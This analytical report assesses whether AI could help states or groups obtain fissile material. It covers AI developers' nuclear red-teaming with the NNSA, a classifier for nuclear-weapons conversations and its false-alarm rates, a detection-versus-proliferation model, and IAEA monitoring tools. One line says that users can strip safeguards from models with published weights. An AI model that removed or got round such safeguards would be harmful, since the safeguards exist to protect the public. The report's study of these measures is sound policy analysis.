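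The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced AI, held workshops in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, which also published the other studies from that year. The participants considered the narrower question of whether AI could help somebody steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear facility. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* explains that they set aside weapons development because so much of the relevant information is classified. They thought AI was more likely to make existing threats worse than to create new ones, and that material, not knowledge, remained the main bottleneck.

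Case Lackner and Kara drew on the same series of discussions, so their agreement on this is not independent confirmation. They add that some experts were unsure how much the newest models contribute, because older software could already sift through large amounts of data. The forum funded the series, and its members would presumably rather hear that the solution is better-guarded buildings than restrictions on their models. But the National Academies, which have no such interest, also regard the material as the hardest thing for a terrorist group to get.

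| Assessment | Method | States | Non-state groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Degtyarev | Survey of AI in civilian industry | AI could make production more efficient | Not considered separately |
| Bajema and Zarka | Interviews, survey and workshop | Those with expertise and resources gain most | Easier access to information, but the physical barriers remain |
| Frontier Model Forum; Case Lackner and Kara | Workshops and consultations | Outside the scope | AI could help to plan a theft or sabotage, but material remains the bottleneck |

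None of these studies predicts that AI will let a small group make its own fissile material. They differ mainly in the danger they examine. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that guarding material matters more than restricting knowledge. This makes sense for a group that would have to steal the material, but guarding it offers much less protection against a state that can build a plant to make its own.

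Bajema and Zarka conclude that states with expertise and resources have the most to gain from AI, but also that AI may do more for a country new to nuclear weapons than for an established nuclear power, which has already refined its designs. Together these findings suggest that an industrial state with good engineers and no weapons programme would benefit most. Many such states have chosen not to build a bomb, so the greatest gain in ability may go to countries that have little wish to use it, which would become a worry if they changed their minds.

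Experts told Bajema and Zarka that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably cannot put the answers into practice. This is a fair point about someone who asks a few questions and then tries to build something, but it is less convincing about a state that employs engineers for years and uses AI to train them. People who start with basic questions can become experts, and Kemp's history of the centrifuge shows that ordinary engineers can learn a great deal this way even without AI.

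The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a February 2026 meeting in Washington of more than 60 people from government, industry and research. Participants thought that using AI for weapons research might be less risky than using it to advise leaders on whether to launch a nuclear attack. They were mainly discussing countries that already have nuclear arsenals, where a bad decision could kill millions within hours, so their comparison doesn't imply that AI would be harmless in the hands of a country trying to make its first fissile material.

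### What AI companies have tested

Secrecy makes it hard for a private company to find out whether its models could help somebody build a nuclear weapon. OpenAI faced this problem when it tested o1, a model from 2024, without using classified information. It concluded that the version with safeguards could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but added that a comprehensive test would require help from the US Department of Energy. OpenAI reports that Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote the questions that tested the model's nuclear knowledge. The model was much weaker than those of 2026, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

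Anthropic relies on the government to test its models for nuclear risks. In early 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for American nuclear weapons. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, calls testing AI for nuclear and radiological risks a "national security imperative". WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Anthropic first put one of its models into a Top Secret computer system so that the agency could examine it. The NNSA has since tested successive models by trying to get dangerous answers out of them, which is known as red teaming.

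The public does not know how the models did on the NNSA's tests. In its February 2026 system card, Anthropic says that it runs no nuclear-related tests of its own and does not publish the NNSA's results. The agency gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance. Some of this caution is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* says that the forum will publish its work only after experts have reviewed it, since even a well-meant publication could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it.

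In the February card, Anthropic considered whether a model could substantially help a state with moderate resources, which is the question that matters most for fissile material. Such help might be a new weapon design, much faster progress or much lower technical barriers. Anthropic judged that its models fell short of this, but the supporting tests it describes are biological. In one, 20 biologists with doctorates spent up to 20 hours each designing new biological methods. Those who used AI scored about twice as high as those who had only the internet, although the graders did not generally consider any of the plans highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic knows the nuclear evidence only in outline, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is as reassuring as the biological evidence.

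Anthropic's September 2026 card contains even less on the subject. Its contents list includes tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks but no nuclear section. Anthropic says its compliance framework, which California law requires it to publish, does cover nuclear and radiological threats, so the missing section is not evidence that the NNSA has stopped its tests. But the card doesn't report how the new model performed on them.

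The September card also considers whether AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not, because the model had not doubled the pace of the company's own research and was not close to replacing its senior scientists. This is a sensible test of whether AI can push forward the world's most advanced research, but it is less informative about a state trying to catch up. That state's engineers may be far less capable than Anthropic's, so they could gain a lot from a model that still falls short of the best scientists.

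### What the companies' safeguards can do

After a year of red teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic also built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. The agency listed signs that a conversation might concern the development of nuclear weapons, and kept the list's secrecy level low enough for Anthropic to use it. The company then turned the list into the classifier. Since the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts. Anthropic reports that it caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

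These percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. In real use hardly any conversations are, so even a low false-alarm rate would produce many more false alarms than genuine ones. The test was too small to rule out such a rate. If it used 400 prompts, for example, about 110 were harmless, and a perfect score on those is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of 2% or 3%. When Anthropic tried the classifier on some of its real traffic, it wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A second program, which examined flagged conversations in groups, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of the company's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

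A filter like this can make it harder for an individual to get help with a weapon. It is less suited to slowing fissile material production, because so much of that work is ordinary engineering and management. Advanced states can also train specialised models of their own, as Bajema and Zarka point out. Case Lackner and Zarka note that when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, users can remove its safeguards. Company safeguards therefore constrain individuals and small groups most, and they could not make the material anyway. The safeguards may still constrain poorer states, which Bajema and Zarka expect to rely on publicly available AI.

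The Frontier Model Forum suggests that testing the security of nuclear facilities may be more useful than testing AI models for dangerous knowledge. That would help against theft. To address production, He and Degtyarev proposed that governments control the transfer of advanced computing equipment and sensitive data from nuclear plants, both of which AI depends on. They thought controlling the algorithms was hopeless because they are available worldwide.

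Computing equipment is also hard to control, because the chips that might help a weapons programme also run ordinary businesses. Plant data has far fewer legitimate users. Keeping it secret would not stop AI from working out new theory, but it would deny a newcomer the records of what goes wrong when machines run for months, which AI cannot find in a textbook.

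## Whether detection would keep up with AI-assisted proliferation, 2025 and 2026

Filters on AI models and controls on chips or plant data would at best slow a state that wanted AI's help to produce fissile material, so much would depend on whether other governments noticed in time. Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of how technology that helps a state build a bomb in secret competes with technology that helps others detect it. In their fastest AI scenario, even a very large investment in detection makes almost no difference, but a different assumption about physical limits reverses that result.

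### How the model works

The model tracks two indices over the ten years from 2025. An enabling index represents everything that makes a secret programme easier, from 3D printing to AI, and starts at 20. A detection index represents the world's ability to discover such a programme. It starts at 50 because Allison and Herzog think inspectors and intelligence services currently have the advantage. The units have no physical meaning, and only the gap between the two indices affects the result.

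The enabling index follows an S-shaped curve. It grows almost exponentially at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling of 120:

Enabling index after t years = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate, g, depends on the scenario. If there were no ceiling, the index would double about every three years in "Limited AI" (g = 0.23 a year), every 25 months in "Disruptive AI" (0.33), and every seven months in "Transformative AI" (1.19). Twenty-five months is roughly the interval between OpenAI's models GPT-4 and o3, and doubling every seven months matches the pace at which some AI capabilities were improving in 2025.

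The detection index rises in steps, because governments and inspectors have usually improved their methods after a crisis. Ordinary progress adds 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, for a final level of 59. Allison and Herzog also consider a "moonshot", a rapid international investment in detection that adds 12 points in year 1 and 10 points in each of years 3 and 6, for a final level of 82.

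The gap is the enabling index minus the detection index, and it determines the chance that others discover an attempt:

Chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The chance of detection changes abruptly around the point where the two indices are equal. It is 98% when detection is ten points ahead and 12% when it is ten points behind. It never falls below 10%, because something may always give a programme away. The moonshot raises the 0.4 in the formula to 0.6, which makes the change even more abrupt. Allison and Herzog also print an earlier version of the formula with the opposite sign, which would make detection more likely the further it fell behind. The version here fits their definitions and reproduces their results.

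Finally, they assume that states start secret weapons programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. They get this figure by giving each of about ten technologically advanced states a 0.5% chance per year. As a check, they count four secret programmes discovered since 1991 and exclude two that began earlier, which gives a rate of 0.06. The check is loose, because Iran's centrifuge work also began before 1991, the list omits Libya, and nobody can count programmes that are still secret. The results are proportional to this rate, so if states start programmes twice as often, every result below doubles.

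### Why the results come out as they do

When the enabling index is clearly ahead of detection, 90% of attempts go undetected. At an expected 0.05 attempts a year, that adds 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 undetected attempts a year. Undetected attempts hardly accumulate while detection is clearly ahead, so the expected number over ten years is about 0.045 times the number of years in which the enabling index leads.

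| AI scenario | Investment in detection | Years the enabling index leads | 0.045 × years | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Ordinary | 3.7 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Disruptive | Ordinary | 5.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Transformative | Ordinary | 8.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Limited | Moonshot | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive | Moonshot | 2.8 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Transformative | Moonshot | 8.6 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

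An expected number of 0.40 means a 33% chance of at least one undetected programme in the decade.

The moonshot fails in the Transformative scenario because it arrives too late. The enabling index passes 50 after about 13 months. By then the first step of the moonshot has just raised detection to 62, but this keeps detection ahead for only about four more months. When the second step comes, in year 3, the enabling index is already at 105, and no later step can catch up with it.

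Allison and Herzog then add opportunism, the possibility that more states will try if they think they can get away with it. Attempts become much more frequent once the gap reaches about 40 points, and can rise to four times the original rate. The results for the three scenarios are now 0.17, 0.36 and 1.44 with ordinary detection, and 0.00, 0.13 and 0.90 with the moonshot.

The result jumps to 1.44 because the gap grows so large, settling at a little over 60 points. States then start programmes at more than three and a half times the original rate, and undetected attempts accumulate at an average of about 0.16 a year for 8.9 years. The moonshot narrows the final gap to 38 points. The result then falls to 0.90 because fewer states try, although the chance of catching those that do hardly improves.

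These extra attempts are the most speculative part of the model, and Allison and Herzog say they chose the numbers for plausibility, not from precedent. The steady rate of new weapons projects after the centrifuge arrived doesn't rule out opportunism, but it doesn't support a fourfold increase.

### The ceiling decides the answer

The ceiling of 120 represents physical limits, because a state still has to process material in real equipment however good AI becomes at design. But 120 is well above 82, the highest level detection reaches. Allison and Herzog have therefore assumed that technology can eventually overtake detection even in the moonshot, and the growth rate determines only how soon that happens.

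The next table recalculates the Transformative scenario with lower ceilings. It uses the same equations, starting points and growth rate, and leaves out opportunism.

| Ceiling on the enabling index | Ordinary detection | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| 120 (published) | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 80 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 70 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

If the enabling index is capped at 70, the moonshot prevents about nine-tenths of the undetected attempts instead of almost none. The index still exceeds detection for about six months, but detection rises to 72 in year 3 and stays higher from then on. AI improves just as fast in this version, so its speed matters much less than how much it can eventually help a secret programme. Without the moonshot, detection never exceeds 59, so the lower ceiling makes almost no difference.

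Allison and Herzog tested how sensitive their results were to the ceiling, but only for values between 100 and 140. All of these are above 82, so their tests could not reveal the reversal.

Nobody can say whether a ceiling of 70 is more realistic than one of 120, because the scale is invented and the figure of 82 is as much an assumption as the ceiling. The ceiling represents how far AI could reduce the industrial footprint and lead time of a weapons programme. That is the question in dispute, and the model cannot be used to settle it. If a state will still need a plant, a supply of uranium and months of testing, outsiders will always have something to find, and a low ceiling is the better description. A high ceiling describes a world closer to Bostrom's "easy nukes".

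Two other assumptions favour the proliferator. The faster scenarios take their growth rates from the progress of AI models, but the index is supposed to measure the ability to carry out a secret nuclear programme. An AI system that doubles its abilities in seven months doesn't halve the time it takes to build a plant or run a machine until it fails. If Montgomery is right that states struggle to absorb new technology, the index should rise more slowly still. The second assumption is that detection improves by the same steps in all three scenarios, although inspectors and intelligence agencies could use better AI too.

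The model's formula makes discovery practically certain at the starting gap of 30 points, which is too optimistic, because the secret programmes of 1991 to 2009 went undiscovered for a median of about six years. The model also leaves out lead time. It counts an attempt as either found or missed, so a programme found the day before it produces enough material counts the same as one found in its first year.

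Allison and Herzog describe the model as a heuristic, "not intended as a predictive tool", and published an online version so that others could try different assumptions. It is useful for that purpose, but quoting 0.40 or 1.44 as an estimate of the risk would be a mistake.

### What AI does for monitoring today

The IAEA collects far more information than its staff can examine closely. It acquired 556 satellite images in 2017, according to the Oak Ridge National Laboratory report *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024). By 2025 the number was above 2,800, and the agency also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA has about 870 safeguards staff, including a core group of about 275 inspectors. So far, AI has mainly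 helped by reducing how much people have to examine.

The clearest measured result comes from video review. Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards authority, review footage that cameras at nuclear sites record between inspections. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, built a tool that picks out the moments when something relevant may have happened. In one six-month period, it cut the number of events that needed manual review from 700 to 11, according to the Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). Euratom is now introducing the tool across the EU.

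Nuclear sites differ so much that a single general model would work badly. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that takes a vision model already trained on ordinary pictures and adds a small classifier for each camera and each area of interest. The inspector trains the classifiers interactively and has to label only some of the examples. IAEA staff co-wrote the paper, and the inspectorates tested the tool.

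The 98% figure measures the work saved, not the share of diversions the tool would catch. Real diversions are so rare that inspectors have hardly any footage of them to test the tool on. Better video review makes it harder to remove material from a known plant and frees inspectors for other work, but it can't find undeclared plants because the cameras are inside declared facilities.

Software can help with detection by comparing two satellite images of the same place and marking what has changed, such as new construction. Parada and colleagues consider this one of the more achievable uses of AI in the near term. The main difficulty is a shortage of training examples, because there have been few secret nuclear sites and governments keep many of the images to themselves. An expert also has to label each image before a model can learn from it. A program trained this way should be better at noticing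 a new building at a known site than at recognising an enrichment plant in an ordinary industrial district.

The IAEA also collects scientific papers, news and government records to check whether a country's research matches what it has declared. Its analysts have relied on keyword searches, which miss documents that use different words. The agency has built prototypes that rank new documents by relevance and sort them by stage of the fuel cycle. Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude (2024), who work at the agency, say it is also developing software to compare particles from environmental samples with a worldwide database. Fabricated documents and images are a growing problem for this work, since a government could use them to incriminate a rival. AI may help spot fakes, but analysts would still need to confirm where a picture came from.

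Trade data may matter most, because purchases exposed Libya's programme and an AI-assisted programme would still have to buy things. Allison and Herzog report that intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to look for illicit purchases in trade, shipping and financial records. There is no public measure of how well it works. False alarms are probably the main obstacle. If 10 shipments in a million were for a weapons programme and the software wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent ones, investigators would have about 10,000 false alarms to check for at most 10 real cases. Combining trade records with other evidence would reduce the number of false alarms.

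### How far the IAEA has got

The IAEA invited 30 outside experts to Vienna in January 2025 to discuss how it could use AI. Its summary of the workshop, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, reports that AI was already making it quicker to review footage and pick out useful open-source information. It also says that AI cannot replace inspectors and analysts or recommend safeguards conclusions, the agency's formal judgements about whether states are keeping their commitments.

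The summary's claim that AI does not reason and only generates patterns from data is hard to maintain after the mathematical discoveries of 2026. A better argument for leaving the conclusions to people is that a finding against a state can lead to sanctions or worse, and other governments will want evidence that somebody can explain and defend.

In January 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) made AI one of six strategic initiatives, under the name "SGAi". A second initiative, "SGLake", will bring data from different sources into one secure platform. This probably has to come before any new model, since software can't compare a satellite image with a trade record if the two are in separate systems. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists 17 top priorities that need outside support, and four of them concern AI, advanced analysis or shared data.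 Better awareness of nuclear trade is on the full list but not among the 17. The agency also names AI and 3D printing as technologies that might enable proliferation.

A shortage of money may slow all this down. The IAEA's regular budget pays for inspections, but new capabilities depend heavily on voluntary contributions, and the agency describes its budgets as strained. Schiff and Ashtakala, in *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*, find that gaps persist in moving beyond pilot projects. In November 2026 the agency held its first safeguards symposium in four years. Its *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026 / Scientific Programme* (2026) includes topics on deploying AI, overseeing AI tools, and governing technologies that could undermine safeguards.

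This record partly supports the idea that detection improves in steps. The Joint Research Centre says its developers trained the video models quickly on limited data, then spent a long time testing them with inspectors. Better AI will shorten the training much more than the testing. Intelligence agencies may move faster because they have more money and don't have to justify their methods to 190 governments. They also found most past secret programmes. Outsiders can't tell how well these agencies use AI, so nobody can judge the overall pace of detection from the IAEA alone.

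More powerful software cannot replace access to nuclear sites either. An AI system can analyse a satellite picture of a sealed tunnel in seconds, but inspectors need access to weigh the uranium inside. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) warned Iran that, without declarations and visits, it could not rule out that declared material had been diverted.

The agency has a way to adjust if AI makes production faster. It estimates how long each possible route to a weapon would take a particular state, and groups the routes by whether they would take two years or less, two to five years, or five years or more. It gives more attention to shorter routes that involve sensitive material or processes. The estimates rely partly on a standard model of an undeclared plant, which experts from member states helped define, so the agency could revise its estimates directly if it had evidence that AI was shortening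 the work.

So far this would help least in the states where better detection is most needed. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency had applied its refined method to 45 states by mid-2025. All of them had an Additional Protocol and had already satisfied inspectors that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. The agency plans to adapt the method for other states later. It has also had to do the work with its existing resources, so paying closer attention to one route may mean paying less to another.

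### Better detection, controls or fewer motives

Governments could spend more on detection, restrict the technology that helps proliferators, or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. The table applies each policy to the Transformative scenario with opportunism. The first column of results gives Allison and Herzog's figures, and the second gives figures recalculated with a lower ceiling.

| Policy | Ceiling of 120 | Ceiling of 70 |
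|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 1.44 | 0.44 |
| Moonshot in detection | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Slow the enabling technology to the Disruptive rate | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Prevent the extra attempts that opportunism causes | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Detection is the least effective policy if the ceiling is high and the most effective if it is low. The policies differ greatly in cost and difficulty, so the table can't show which is the best value.

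Allison and Herzog propose an international initiative of governments, inspectors and technology companies to improve detection sooner. It would fund prizes and prototypes, get promising tools into use faster, and pay people to look for new routes to a bomb before a proliferator finds them. They argue that when AI is advancing fast, bringing an improvement forward by two years reduces risk more than doubling its size. In their equations, this holds for ordinary improvements in the Transformative scenario, but the gain is tiny, from about 0.40 to 0.39 without opportunism. In the Disruptive scenario, doubling the size of the improvements helps more.

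They also recommend raising the minimum chance of detection, for instance by taking environmental samples over wider areas. They say that raising it from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. But under their formula, this would reduce the share of missed attempts only from 90% to 85%, which cuts the risk by about 6%. To halve the risk, the minimum would have to reach 55%. Wider sampling may still be worthwhile, depending on what it can detect.

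**Controls on technology.** Allison and Herzog suggest export controls that cover AI models with published weights, limits on sharing weights, and features that let inspectors check how manufacturing machines have been used. Such measures would have to cut the growth of the enabling index by almost three-quarters to bring it from the Transformative rate to the Disruptive rate. If they halved the growth, detection would fall behind about a year later, and the result without opportunism would drop from 0.40 to 0.35.

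Governments seem unlikely to slow general-purpose AI that much because of nuclear proliferation alone, given the commercial demand for it. Some may want to slow AI for other reasons, and proliferation would add a little to their case. Controls on specialised equipment and uranium compounds affect far fewer people. In the model, they would act more like a lower ceiling than slower growth, because they make it harder to turn any design into a plant, however good the design is. A lower ceiling makes investment in detection worthwhile, so physical controls and better monitoring strengthen each other.

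Allison and Herzog, like Kemp, think that states seek nuclear weapons mainly because they feel insecure. To reduce states' motives, they suggest security guarantees tailored to particular states and shared international arrangements for supplying nuclear fuel. In their model, halving the number of attempts halves the number that go undetected, whatever AI can do. No other policy's effect depends so little on the ceiling.

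Nobody knows how to halve the number of attempts, and current events are pushing it up. Nuclear-news' *IAEA General Conference opens amid growing nuclear proliferation concerns* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the IAEA's annual conference in September 2026 that the drivers of proliferation were accelerating while the guardrails against it were falling. A security guarantee also commits the guarantor to a possible war, and a state that doubts the guarantee may keep the option of building weapons anyway.

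Better detection is the easiest of these policies to start now. It would also help against programmes that use no AI, and it doesn't require rival governments to agree on limits for an industry they all want to lead. But the North Korean case showed that detection achieves little unless other governments are able and willing to act on what they learn.
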